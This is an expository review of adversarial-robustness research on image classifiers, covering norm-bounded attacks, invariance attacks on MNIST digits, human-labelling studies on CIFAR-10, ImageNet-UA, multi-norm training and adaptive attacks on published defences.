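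| L∞ at 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ at 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| L0, automatic, about 26 pixels | 55% |

MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, which helps explain the jump from 26% to 88% when the budget increases by only 0.1. Suppose someone wants to turn a 3 into an 8. At a budget of 0.3, they can raise the added strokes from 0 to 0.3 and lower the existing strokes from 1 to 0.7, so the added strokes are still fainter by 0.4. At 0.4, the values are 0.4 and 0.6, a difference of only 0.2. Many people would probably read the result as a single grey 8.

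A classifier may still label the altered image a 3. Jacobsen and colleagues discuss a model that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and the rest black. Ordinary L∞ noise rarely pushes a pixel across that threshold, so the model is very hard to fool in the usual test. But the filter also undoes the alteration, turning the added strokes, at 0.4, black and the original strokes, at 0.6, white. The network then receives the original digit and still classifies it as a 3.

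Tramèr and colleagues measured how often various models agreed with people on the automatically altered digits whose label had changed. An undefended network agreed on 33% at a budget of 0.3 and 51% at 0.4. A network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on none at that budget. Binary-ABS, a defence that converts its input to black and white, agreed on none at 0.3 and 8% at 0.4, although its published robust accuracy at 0.4 was 60%. These percentages are based on only about 21 pictures at the smaller budget and 37 at the larger one. The undefended network was wrong on most of the pictures at 0.3, so the defences made an existing weakness worse.

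A mathematical proof of robustness didn't help a model match human labels. Zhang and colleagues had published a model proven to classify at least 87% of the test set correctly under any L∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic pictures at that budget, it gave the original label 96 times but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing.

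Tramèr and colleagues report the agreement on the automatic pictures as 63% in one place and 60% in another. The 63% appears in their account of the experiment itself and fits their other numbers. People changed their label on 37 of the 100 pictures, so a model that always kept the original label would agree with them on about 63. The certified model departed from the original label only four times, so its agreement must be within about four points of that. This doesn't rule out 60%, but the argument holds with either figure.

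The certificate is mathematically valid, and the model's answer did stay constant. But the claim of 87% robust accuracy also depends on the right answer staying constant, and at a bound of 0.4 it doesn't. The certified model therefore fully satisfies the rule as written but fails its intent on most of the handmade digits, though nobody designed it to do so.

### Why ordinary test scores don't reveal the error

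A model can ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still read normal digits well, partly because MNIST contains few borderline pictures. Its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an unlimited supply of such digits might include none like their altered ones.

They illustrate the rest of the explanation with an invented task. Each example has a true label z, which is +1 or −1. One feature, x₁, equals z/2, and people judge the label by it alone. A second feature, x₂, is either +1 or −1. It is almost unrelated to the label in the wider world, but it nearly always equals z in the tidied dataset used for training and testing.

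An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.99 can move x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49, reversing its sign, but can only lower x₂ from 1 to 0.01. A model that relies on x₁ therefore fails under attack and one that relies on x₂ does not, so training for robustness at this budget favours x₂. The resulting model scores almost perfectly on the dataset, with or without an attack, but is wrong whenever someone changes x₁, the feature that decides the label.

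MNIST has features like x₂. The number of pixels brighter than one half should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but in this dataset it predicts 8s fairly well, and L∞ changes of 0.4 hardly affect the count. One remedy is to train the model not to rely on such features. When Tramèr and colleagues added small random rotations and shifts to adversarial training, their models agreed with people more often on the altered digits. Models trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

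### Photographs at the usual budget

Defenders of norm bounds can fairly object that a change of 0.4 is enormous and that digits are unusually easy to redraw. Photographs are harder to alter in this way, and the standard bound for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is only 3% of the pixel range. But Tramèr and colleagues point to two defences designed to withstand 32/255 on CIFAR-10, and to earlier work in which perturbations of that size could turn a picture of one class into another. In other earlier work, changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers. Tramèr and colleagues also interpret the cat beneath the wavy bands differently from most people in the field. They say that at 16/255 the pattern can make the picture look like a shower curtain, which is a valid ImageNet label.

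*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence at the standard budget. The researchers trained an unusually robust CIFAR-10 classifier and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The model still labeled 7,371 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly, a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The researchers then examined the other 2,629.

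Three people labelled each of these attacked pictures and rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, was the fourth judge. The researchers counted a picture as valid if two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this lenient standard, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed what the label said.

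For 39% of the invalid pictures, or roughly 280, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the model. The researchers call these pictures deceptive, and some clearly show an animal that was not in the original. The remaining invalid pictures are ambiguous, with no recognisable object.

The deceptive pictures are not strictly invariance attacks, because the model changed its answer along with the people. They show the other side of the trade-off from MNIST, where defences earned credit for keeping an answer that had become wrong. On CIFAR-10, a defence lost credit for giving an answer that most of the judges shared. In a contest, the attacker would have earned a point for each of the 280 pictures, which counts as gaming if the bound was meant to preserve the label.

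Bartoldson and colleagues used the same judgements to estimate human accuracy on the whole attacked test set. They assumed that people would label the other 7,371 pictures correctly, added the average number the three judges got right among the 2,629, and arrived at 90.46%. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 85.31%.

That ceiling is a rough estimate. All three judges belonged to the research team and knew the dataset well. Nobody checked the assumption about the 7,371 pictures, which can only raise the estimate. The attack targeted one network, not people, so the 90% figure doesn't measure human robustness in general. An attacker who tried to fool people within 8/255 might push their accuracy lower.

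Another problem works in the opposite direction. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, and some are hard to read even when clean. The judges' average accuracy was 25% higher on the clean versions of the 2,629 pictures than on the attacked ones, but they still mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean ones. By the method that gave 90.46%, their accuracy with no attack would be about 96 or 97%. The attack therefore accounts for perhaps six or seven of the missing ten points, and the quality of the pictures for the rest.

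### The leaderboard and the human ceiling

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, lets readers compare this ceiling with the best models. In April 2026, the top model on its CIFAR-10 list for 8/255 was still the one Bartoldson and colleagues had published two years earlier, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. MeanSparse, in second place, has a higher AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but stronger attacks cut its robust accuracy to 73.10%. The leaderboard ranks models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack, which is more sensible than ranking them by AutoAttack score.

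The choice of score matters because Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, uses AutoAttack alone and names MeanSparse as the most robust model. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary classifiers in July 2026 and counted 98 robust models in the CIFAR-10 list, all published between 2018 and 2024. The top of the list has therefore not changed for some time. Before that, scores on the leaderboard rose steadily, from 44.04% for the 2018 version of Mądry and colleagues' defence to 65.87% for the best entry from 2020 and 71.07% for the best from 2023.

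The best model scores about 17 percentage points below the estimated human ceiling, and the gap stays about the same when the invalid pictures are removed. Bartoldson and colleagues recalculated both figures on the 9,273 valid pictures and got 79.49% for the model and 96.46% for people. The invalid pictures lower the score that any model can be expected to reach, but they don't explain why the best model falls so far short of people. Most of its errors were on pictures that at least one or two of the judges could still read.

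The same researchers also fitted curves to hundreds of training runs to predict how robust accuracy grows with more computing power and data. The curves level off near 90%, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. The match between this plateau and the human figure, also near 90%, may be partly luck, because the plateau is extrapolated far beyond any existing model and the human figure includes errors that people made on blurry pictures with no attack.

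A human ceiling of 90% still changes how one should read the leaderboard. The best model is 16 points below that ceiling, though it is 26 points below 100%. A future model that scored 95% would not be better than people at seeing through attacks. Its score would be a sign of excessive invariance, because any model above the ceiling would have to keep the original label on pictures that no longer match it.

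### Stronger defences and more meaningful attacks

Bartoldson and colleagues found so many deceptive pictures partly because their model was hard to fool. Attacks on an undefended network usually add a pattern that looks like faint static. Adversarial training stops many of these patterns from working, so the attacks that still succeed tend to alter edges, textures and colours that people also use to recognise objects. An earlier study by Gaziv and colleagues, which the researchers cite, found that perturbations fool people more easily when the attacker computes them on a robust network.

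*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a small demonstration of the same effect. Fort attacked a classifier that views a picture at several resolutions and combines the answers of many layers of a network. With changes kept within 8/255, one attack changed the classifier's answer from "house" to "road" and another from "sea" to "mountain". At a lecture at EPFL in November 2024, Fort showed the audience both attacked pictures with a short list of classes to choose from, and they overwhelmingly chose "road" and "mountain".

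This is weak evidence for anything beyond those two pictures. Fort doesn't report how many people answered, how they voted, or how many successful attacks the examples were chosen from. People in a lecture hall can influence each other, and a short list of labels pushes unsure viewers to pick one when they might otherwise have said "a blurry house" or nothing at all. Fort writes that such cases were not infrequent, but gives no count. Two pictures are enough to show that a change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what people report seeing, but Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 pictures are a much better guide to how often it happens.

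Research on vision in the brain offers some indirect support. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) used neural networks to predict how regions of the human brain respond to pictures of faces, bodies and places. Perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks changed the pictures in meaningful ways and also affected other networks, while those computed on ordinary networks often failed to transfer. The study measured these effects on models of the brain and left experiments on people for later, so it makes the mechanism plausible but does not test it.

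If this pattern holds, the norm bound becomes less suitable as defences improve. At 8/255, an attacker facing an undefended classifier will find a meaningless pattern that fools it before finding a picture whose true label has changed, so it hardly matters whether the bound allows such pictures. As defences get stronger, these pictures make up a growing share of the remaining errors, and that share had reached 28% for Bartoldson and colleagues' model.

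### Would a smaller budget solve the problem?

The simplest reply is to choose a smaller ε. The trade-off argument supports this, and so do the MNIST results, where far fewer labels changed at ε = 0.3 than at 0.4. On this view, Tramèr and colleagues found a badly chosen ε rather than a flaw in norm bounds.

A smaller budget would weaken the test for most pictures, though, because a single ε that is safe for every picture must suit the most fragile one. On CIFAR-10, the attacks on the leading model made about 7% of the test pictures invalid. If organisers cut the budget to protect those, they would stop testing the other 93% against larger changes that people can still handle. Bartoldson and colleagues propose keeping the budget and removing the invalid pictures from the test. This is more precise but takes more work, because the set of invalid pictures depends on the model under attack, so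 people would have to judge a new set for each strong defence. Switching to another norm would not easily solve the problem either, since Tramèr and colleagues also prove that no simple distance can match human labels.

The more serious objection is that smaller budgets may not prevent the damage to the model. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks at L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and tested each on their invariance attacks. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on invariance attacks at 0.3 and above. By contrast, a network trained at 0.3 has very little resistance to normal attacks at 0.4. Adversarial training thus seems to make a model insensitive to meaningful changes well beyond the training budget, even though it gives insensitivity to meaningless changes only up to that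 budget.

This finding is compatible with the case for a smaller budget, because the altered digits at 0.3 lie outside the norm ball of 0.2. A contest at 0.2 would never include them, and its scores would be valid for the pictures it did include. A smaller budget therefore fixes the scoring rule, but someone who deploys the winning model still gets a classifier that is worse than an undefended one at detecting certain real changes, and the contest score doesn't reflect this weakness.

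It is unclear how much this matters outside MNIST. The evidence is a few dozen altered digits from one dataset, whose labels depend on a few strokes. The deceptive CIFAR-10 pictures even suggest that photographs don't have this problem, since a strongly defended model changed its answer on them in the same way people did. But Bartoldson and colleagues looked only at pictures that had fooled their model. Any invariance errors would be among the 7,371 pictures on which the model kept its answer, and the judges never saw those.

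## Which barely noticeable attacks does the norm bound exclude?

A norm bound should exclude the pineapple and the redrawn digits, but it doesn't. It can also exclude changes that hardly affect a picture, such as the ten white specks on a digit. The best-documented case involves a digit classifier that withstood every permitted attack for years.

### The MNIST challenge

In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack one of their models in the *MNIST Challenge* (2017). The model was a small network with two convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns, and one fully connected layer, which combines them. They had adversarially trained it at an L∞ budget of 0.3, and entrants had to obey the same limit.

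In the first, black-box phase, the organisers published the training code and the network's design but kept its learned parameters secret. They also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file so that anyone could check afterwards that they had not swapped the model. Entrants submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test digits, and a script checked that the changes were allowed before measuring the model's accuracy. The organisers' own best attack reduced accuracy to 96.08%. The best submission, which used a neural network to generate perturbations, reduced it to 92.76%.

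The organisers released the parameters that October and opened a white-box leaderboard in November.

| Date | White-box attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | 89.62% |
| May 2018 | First outside submission | 88.85% |
| January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

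Twelve submissions over almost four years lowered the accuracy by 1.62 percentage points, or 162 of the 10,000 digits. The first accounted for nearly half of that drop. Adding random restarts to plain PGD had lowered the accuracy more than all twelve combined. The organisers stopped taking entries in May 2022.

Such slow progress is good evidence that the model's true robust accuracy within the norm ball is not far below 88%, because the attackers had the parameters and plenty of time, and tried quite different methods. But they all searched the same ball, so their results don't show how the model handles digits just outside it.

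### How the elastic-net attack makes specks

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, presented an attack that tends to produce specks rather than haze. The name is short for "elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks", after a statistical technique that penalises the L1 and L2 norms together. Given an original picture x₀ and a wrong label t, the attack looks for the picture x that minimises

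$$c\, f(x,t) + \beta\,\|x-x_0\|_1 + \|x-x_0\|_2^2$$

with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The first term measures how far the network is from giving the label t, and the other two measure the size of the perturbation. The constant c balances the first term against the others, and the program searches for a suitable value. The function f is

$$f(x,t) = \max\left\{\max_{j \ne t} Z_j(x) - Z_t(x),\; -\kappa\right\}$$

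where Z_j(x) is the network's raw score for class j. The difference is positive as long as some other class beats t, and negative once t is ahead. The number κ, the confidence setting, is the lead at which f stops falling. With κ = 0, the attack has no reason to go on once t draws level. With κ = 50, it keeps changing the picture until t leads by 50. A larger lead takes a larger perturbation, but the wrong label is then more likely to survive when the attacker shows the picture to a different network.

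The L1 term makes the changes few and large. Changing one pixel by 1 gives a squared L2 norm of 1, while changing ten pixels by 0.1 each gives only 0.1, so an attack that minimises the squared L2 norm will spread its changes out. The L1 norm is 1 in both cases. Since spreading the changes doesn't reduce it, the attack does better to concentrate on the pixels that affect the answer most. With β = 0 the L1 term disappears, leaving Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

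The program enforces this preference with a shrinking step. After each gradient step, it resets every pixel that is within β of its original value and moves every other pixel back towards its original value by β. With β = 0.01, changes of 0.008, 0.03 and 0.5 become 0, 0.02 and 0.49. A pixel with little influence on the answer therefore stays at its original value. Even a β as small as 0.01 matters, because the program subtracts it in full at each of up to 1,000 steps, whereas it multiplies the gradient by a step size that starts at 0.01 and then decreases.

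On an undefended MNIST network, raising EAD's β from 0 to 0.01 cut the average L1 norm from 22.6 to 13.6 but raised the average largest change from 0.51 to 0.85. EAD succeeded every time at both settings. So did an iterative L∞ attack, with an average largest change of 0.23 and an L1 norm of 71.4. The 0.3 limit would typically allow the L∞ attack's pictures and forbid EAD's, even though EAD's pictures at β = 0.01 contain less than a fifth as much total change.

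### Ignoring the 0.3 limit

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Breaking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tried EAD on the challenge model. They drew 1,000 random test digits, computed each attack on three undefended networks at once, and gave the resulting images to the challenge model. A targeted attack succeeded if the model gave a wrong label chosen at random beforehand, and an untargeted attack succeeded if it gave any wrong label. They tuned every attack for its highest success rate, ignoring the 0.3 limit, so even PGD exceeded it. The table gives the success rates, with the average L1 norm of the successful images in brackets.

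| Attack | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at its best budget | 68.5% (188) | 99.9% (271) |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, κ = 50 | 92.9% (117) | 99.1% (79) |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 27.4% (26) | 39.9% (19) |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 85.8% (50) | 94.5% (34) |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 98.5% (93) | 99.6% (58) |

PGD's best budget was 0.6 in the targeted test and 0.8 in the untargeted one. The most striking result is from the targeted test, where EAD succeeded 98.5% of the time and PGD 68.5%. This slightly overstates EAD's advantage, because PGD reached 75.1% without its random start. In the untargeted test, PGD and EAD at κ = 50 both succeeded almost every time but differed in how much they changed the picture.

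The contrast with the leaderboard is even larger. Attackers who knew every parameter of the model but kept to the 0.3 limit never got its error rate above 12%. Sharma and Chen ignored the limit and, without using the model's parameters, fooled the model on 94.5% of digits with EAD at κ = 30.

They call the 0.3 limit an unrealistic constraint on the attacker and state that their attack works without it. They did not claim a place on the leaderboard, and the organisers' script would have rejected their digits anyway. The attack therefore broke the rule openly rather than gaming it. It also doesn't refute Mądry and colleagues, whose result concerned changes of up to 0.3. It does expose a weakness in the model, which had learned to resist small changes to every pixel. A network can do that largely by rounding pixels to black or white, but rounding doesn't help when a pixel has gone all the way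 from black to white.

### Do the altered digits look clean?

Sharma and Chen say that their altered digits have "minimal visual distortion". They judged this from a set of example pictures and did not ask anyone else to look at the pictures or read the digits.

The pictures also come from a different setting than the headline figure. They were made with EAD at κ = 10, where the untargeted attack succeeded on 39.9% of digits and the targeted one on 27.4%. At κ = 50, where targeted success was 98.5%, the average L1 norm was 93, as much change as turning 93 of the 784 pixels from black to white. The average L2 norm was 7.7, not far below the distance between many digits and their nearest neighbour of another class. Some of the pictures made at κ = 50 may no longer have clearly shown the original digit.

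A small L1 norm also doesn't guarantee that people will still see the original digit. Tramèr and colleagues' L0 attack changed about 26 pixels per digit, and people gave more than half of the results a new label. Unlike EAD, that attack was designed to redraw the digit, so EAD's changes probably alter people's labels less often at the same size, but it is hard to say how much less often without human judges.

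Another weakness of the comparison with PGD is that it doesn't show that the EAD pictures are hard to notice. Sharma and Chen set their κ = 10 EAD pictures beside PGD pictures with a similar largest change, about 0.8. EAD by design changes some pixels a lot and leaves most alone, whereas PGD at 0.8 can cover the whole digit in heavy noise, so the PGD picture looks worse. The comparison does show that the L∞ norm is a poor guide to what people see, since two pictures with nearly the same norm look so different.

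Even with these doubts, a weaker case against the norm bound remains. If the κ = 10 pictures are as clean as the examples, changes that leave a digit perfectly readable fool the challenge model about 40% of the time, and the leaderboard did not show this. The κ = 30 pictures would have been the best ones to show human judges, because that setting had a 94.5% success rate with an L1 norm of only 34.

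### Could the limit simply be higher?

Sharma and Chen tried to counter EAD, which needs large changes to single pixels, by training the model at a larger L∞ budget. They concluded that training cannot succeed above 0.3. At 0.3, their retrained model correctly classified 98.16% of clean digits and 91.14% of attacked ones. At 0.4, both figures fell to 11.35%.

The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones among its 10,000 digits, so a network that answers "1" to everything scores exactly 11.35%. At budgets of 0.5 and above, no training method could have done better, because the attacker can turn every digit into the same grey rectangle. The network's accuracy then can't exceed the share of the most common digit, which is 1.

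Only the result at 0.4 was a real failure of training, and later work has improved on it, notably Zhang and colleagues' model, which was certified at that budget. But robustness at 0.4 wouldn't stop EAD, whose largest changes average 0.8 or more. A budget of 0.4 also allows the redrawn digits, which people read differently from the originals. The specks need a budget of 1, so no single L∞ budget can include them and exclude the redrawn digits.

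### Shifts, warps and tints

Specks have small L0 and L1 norms, so organisers could cover them by adding a second bound, but other harmless changes are large under every norm.

Moving a vertical white stroke, 3 pixels wide and 20 tall, one pixel to the right on a black background turns 20 pixels from white to black and 20 from black to white. The L0 and L1 norms of the change are both 40, the L2 norm is 6.3 and the L∞ norm is 1. Few people would notice the move. If the stroke moves three pixels, it no longer overlaps its old position, and the L2 norm rises to 11. That is more than the distance from a typical MNIST digit to one of another class, even though the stroke's shape hasn't changed. A small rotation also produces a large L2 norm, because it changes the pixels along every edge.

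A slight change in colour can also exceed the norm bound. Suppose warmer light adds 30 steps out of 255 to every red value in a 224 by 224 photograph, making it look a bit redder. The L∞ norm of this change is 30/255, almost four times the usual budget of 8/255. Its L2 norm is about 26, which is more than the 19 it took to replace the goldfinch with a pineapple.

Barely noticeable shifts and tints can exceed the norm bound because the norm is computed from the difference between each pixel and the pixel in the same position in the original. People rely mostly on shapes and on how parts of the picture relate to each other, which shifts and tints leave almost unchanged. At least one contest has included such attacks. The warm-up to *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, a contest without a norm bound, had 1,000 spatial examples alongside its norm-bounded ones.

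### Attacks the defender has not seen

ImageNet-UA is the main benchmark for attacks of this kind. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) announced an early version, and a paper of the same name by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) later expanded it to 19 attacks. Eight of them form the core test, including attacks that warp the picture, lay wood-like rings over it, add snowflakes, add coloured polygons, make the pixels coarser, or change the image inside the JPEG format. The other eleven include a colour attack.

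Each attack is a function A that takes the original picture x and a list of settings δ and returns an altered picture A(x, δ). For the warp, δ sets the distance and direction from each pixel to the point that supplies its new value, and a blur makes neighbouring pixels move together. For the snow, δ sets the brightness of the flakes. The program runs PGD on δ instead of on the pixels. The norm bound limits δ rather than the pixel changes, so a warp with a small δ can change the pixel values by a very large amount.

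The attacker has full access to the model. The defender must not train on any of the test attacks, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model performs against attacks its makers didn't foresee. The score is the average accuracy over the eight core attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack at 4/255 | Warp | Average of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
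| ResNet-50, trained for L∞ at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained for L2 at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, trained for L∞ at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, undefended | 87.3% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2, undefended | 86.1% | 15.3% | 42.6% | 27.7% |

Training for a norm raised the score of ResNet-50, an older standard network, against warping from 1.6% to 10.0% with L∞ and 13.9% with L2. A contest with an L∞ bound would have ranked the two trained versions in the opposite order, because the L2-trained one did worse on the L∞ attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large got nothing right under the L∞ attack, but it beat every norm-trained model in the table against warping.

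The top score of 27.7% may be too high, because the eight core attacks rely on PGD, which can overstate robustness. DINOv2, a large model pretrained on unlabelled pictures, classified 15.3% of pictures correctly under PGD at 4/255, but none when Kaufmann and colleagues used stronger attacks from AutoAttack.

Training for a norm can also lower accuracy on this benchmark. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested the attacks with random settings, which resemble ordinary bad weather or a poor camera more than an opponent. The undefended ResNet-50 scored 55.2% on these and the L∞-trained one 40.6%. Much of the loss reflects the trained model's lower accuracy on clean pictures, but a user more worried about snow than attackers would still be better off without the defence.

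People cope with the attacks far better than any of the models. Kaufmann and colleagues had four raters label each picture from a list and took the majority answer, which was right for 95.4% of clean pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones. Accuracy was 80.2% under the hardest attack, which greys the picture and shifts its colours in horizontal bars, and 92.0% under warping. The comparison somewhat favours people, who chose from fewer labels than the models did and were not the target of the attack, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

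The study tested whether people could still name what a picture showed, not whether they could tell that someone had altered it. ImageNet-UA is therefore strong evidence that norm bounds exclude many attacks that preserve the label, but much weaker evidence that they exclude barely noticeable ones, because its snowflakes and wood rings are easy to see. The small shift and the slight tint are better examples of barely noticeable attacks.

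### Training against several norms at once

If one norm leaves gaps, contest organisers could require robustness to several. The natural score is union accuracy, the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly under every attack. *S2O* (2026), a paper on a training method, points out that this can never exceed the accuracy under the worst single norm. But *Generalist++* (2025) defines union robustness as the average of the accuracies under L∞ and L2 attacks. A model that scores 50% on one and 70% on the other would get 60% by this definition and at most 50% by the usual one, so readers can't compare "union" figures between papers without checking which definition each uses.

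Models built for one norm tend to do badly on such a test. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, tested leading CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard and found all of them weakest against L1 attacks, the kind that EAD represents. Talluri puts the gap at 23.5 percentage points, but describes it in one place as the drop from L∞ to L1 and in another as the difference between average and worst-case robustness. This makes the exact number less reliable than the direction, which is believable and fits the digit results. Talluri also summarises MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that ran nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models. The models did worse than random guessing under the worst attack. Such a worst-case score depends heavily on which attacks are included, because a single overwhelming one is enough to make it very low.

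Adversarial training can include several norms, but resistance to attacks under one norm doesn't guarantee resistance under another. For example, rounding every pixel in an image of a digit to black or white removes a haze of 0.3 but leaves specks, while replacing every pixel with the median of its neighbourhood removes isolated specks but leaves the haze. The two goals are compatible, since a designer could apply both filters, but a network with limited capacity has to learn both at once. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), models trained and tested against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together had lower robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than under a single norm.

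Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, measured these conflicts across 21 attacks. Three were norm attacks, and most of the rest came from the same collection as ImageNet-UA. They took a CIFAR-10 model already trained against L∞ attacks, trained it briefly on one attack at a time, and recorded how its accuracy changed under the others. Overall, the losses outweighed the gains. Training on norm attacks helped against most of the other attacks, but training on most of those other attacks reduced resistance to norm attacks.

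Mixing the attacks worked much better than using them one by one. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that picks one attack at each training step, favouring those that have recently brought the most improvement overall.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Average over 3 norm attacks | Average over 18 other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for L∞ only | 82.9% | 31.1% | 35.9% |
| Then trained on attacks in a fixed order | 82.9% | 54.0% | 48.5% |
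| Then trained on the program's choice of attacks | 85.3% | 52.9% | 50.7% |

Adding more kinds of attack to the mix steadily raised the overall average but slightly lowered the average over the three norms. That loss is small compared with the gain of about 20 points from moving beyond a single norm. In an L∞ contest, however, even a small loss lowers the team's score, and the gain against other attacks does not raise it.

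These averages don't show how the models would do on a union score, and all 21 test attacks were also in the training mix. Kaufmann and colleagues provide a better test of whether training on several norms prepares a model for new attacks. On their CIFAR-10 benchmark, a model trained to resist several norms scored 51.1% against unforeseen attacks, compared with 39.8% for the best single-norm model in the same comparison. But a model trained for L∞ alone, on a much larger set of computer-generated images, reached 51.5%. More training data helped about as much as more norms did, and the study didn't test the two together.

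## Can a defence score well without becoming robust?

A model can score well under a norm bound and still be easy to fool. Sometimes it resists nearly every change inside the norm ball, but by a trick that stops working just outside it. More often, it also makes errors inside the ball, but the attacks used in the test don't find them.

### Rounding away the haze

The simplest trick on digit images is to round every pixel to black or white. An L∞ limit of 0.3 keeps black pixels at or below 0.3 and white ones at or above 0.7, so rounding at 0.5 restores their original values. Only the few grey pixels at the edges of strokes, with values between about 0.2 and 0.8, can cross the threshold.

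Rounding pixels to black or white gives real protection inside the norm ball, and a cleverer attack would not undo it. But if the attacker raises a black pixel to 0.51, the filter turns it fully white, nearly doubling the change. Ten pixels at 0.51 then have the same effect as ten white specks, with an L2 norm of 1.6 instead of 3.2 and an L1 norm of 5.1 instead of 10. Rounding therefore makes specks easier to add within an L1 or L2 bound. It gives no protection against them under an L0 bound, because the L0 norm is 10 either way.

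Adversarial training can produce the same filter without anyone designing it. Mądry and colleagues found that only three of the 32 filters in the first layer of their MNIST network were active. Each one processed a single pixel at a time and output zero for values below a cut-off, so the rest of the network worked from three thresholded copies of the digit. This helps explain why the model resisted haze well but not the specks produced by EAD, the elastic-net attack.

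A cut-off can also mislead someone who tests the model under another norm. Raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.01 leaves it below the cut-off, so the output doesn't change and the gradient at that pixel is zero. PGD with an L2 bound relies on that gradient, so it can't detect that raising the pixel to 0.6 would affect the output. The model's accuracy may then stay high only because the attack failed to find the errors, which is called gradient masking.

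### A deliberately worthless defence

The organisers of the 2018 contest *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* built a defence to show how easy gradient masking is. Their warm-up round used three fixed attacks, two of which stayed within a norm ball and used only the model's outputs. The organisers took an ordinary classifier, added random noise to each incoming picture, and replaced the output probabilities with a 1 for the top class and a 0 for the other. This defence, which they called "uninteresting", completely stopped both norm-bounded attacks.

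One of those attacks, SPSA, estimates the gradient by making small changes to the picture and comparing the probabilities the model returns. If a change lowers the probability of "bird" from 0.93 to 0.92, it is in a useful direction. If the model returns 1 both times, the comparison gives no direction. The other attack uses only the label. It moves along the boundary between the two classes, but the noise shifts that boundary slightly at every query, so the attack can't follow it.

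The remaining attack in the warm-up tried shifts and rotations by brute force. The organisers note that their trick doesn't work there, because the attack doesn't use gradients.

An attacker who had read the code would also get past this defence. They could skip the step that turns scores into 0 and 1, compute the gradient on the underlying scores, and average it over many draws of the noise. Researchers call an attack adaptive if it is tailored to a particular defence. The warm-up's attacks were fixed in advance, so the organisers planned a main contest in which attackers could study each defence.

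### Thirteen published defences

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) looked for the same weakness in serious research, testing thirteen defences from recent papers at three leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all the papers already included an adaptive attack. The team still got past all thirteen defences using well-known techniques, and the original researchers confirmed the results for twelve of them.

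| Defence | Accuracy before | Accuracy under the new attack | What the new attack did |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% | 0.16% | Estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 small nudges |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Took larger steps and more of them, restarted, then added a different attack |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% | Removed operations that spoiled the gradient, then tried several target labels |
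| Mixup inference | 57% | 43.9% | Averaged the gradient over the defence's random choices |

The k-winners-take-all defence deliberately masks gradients. In each layer, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. An attacker can recover the overall slope by averaging over many small changes to the picture. The model was also adversarially trained, but it ended up less robust than adversarial training alone would have made it.

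The ensemble, by contrast, did not seem to mask its gradients. The original evaluation used only ten attack steps of ε/10, the same settings TSAIL used in the 2017 contest, and the attacks had probably not converged. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Raising the number of steps to 250 then cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. A newer attack succeeded on the remaining pictures.

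The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, so accuracy that high means the attack failed.

Tramèr and colleagues avoid calling the underlying ideas worthless, and some of the defended models kept part of their accuracy. The mixup defence's accuracy fell only to 43.9%, but an adversarially trained model without mixup scored 42.5%, so nearly all of the remaining accuracy came from the adversarial training.

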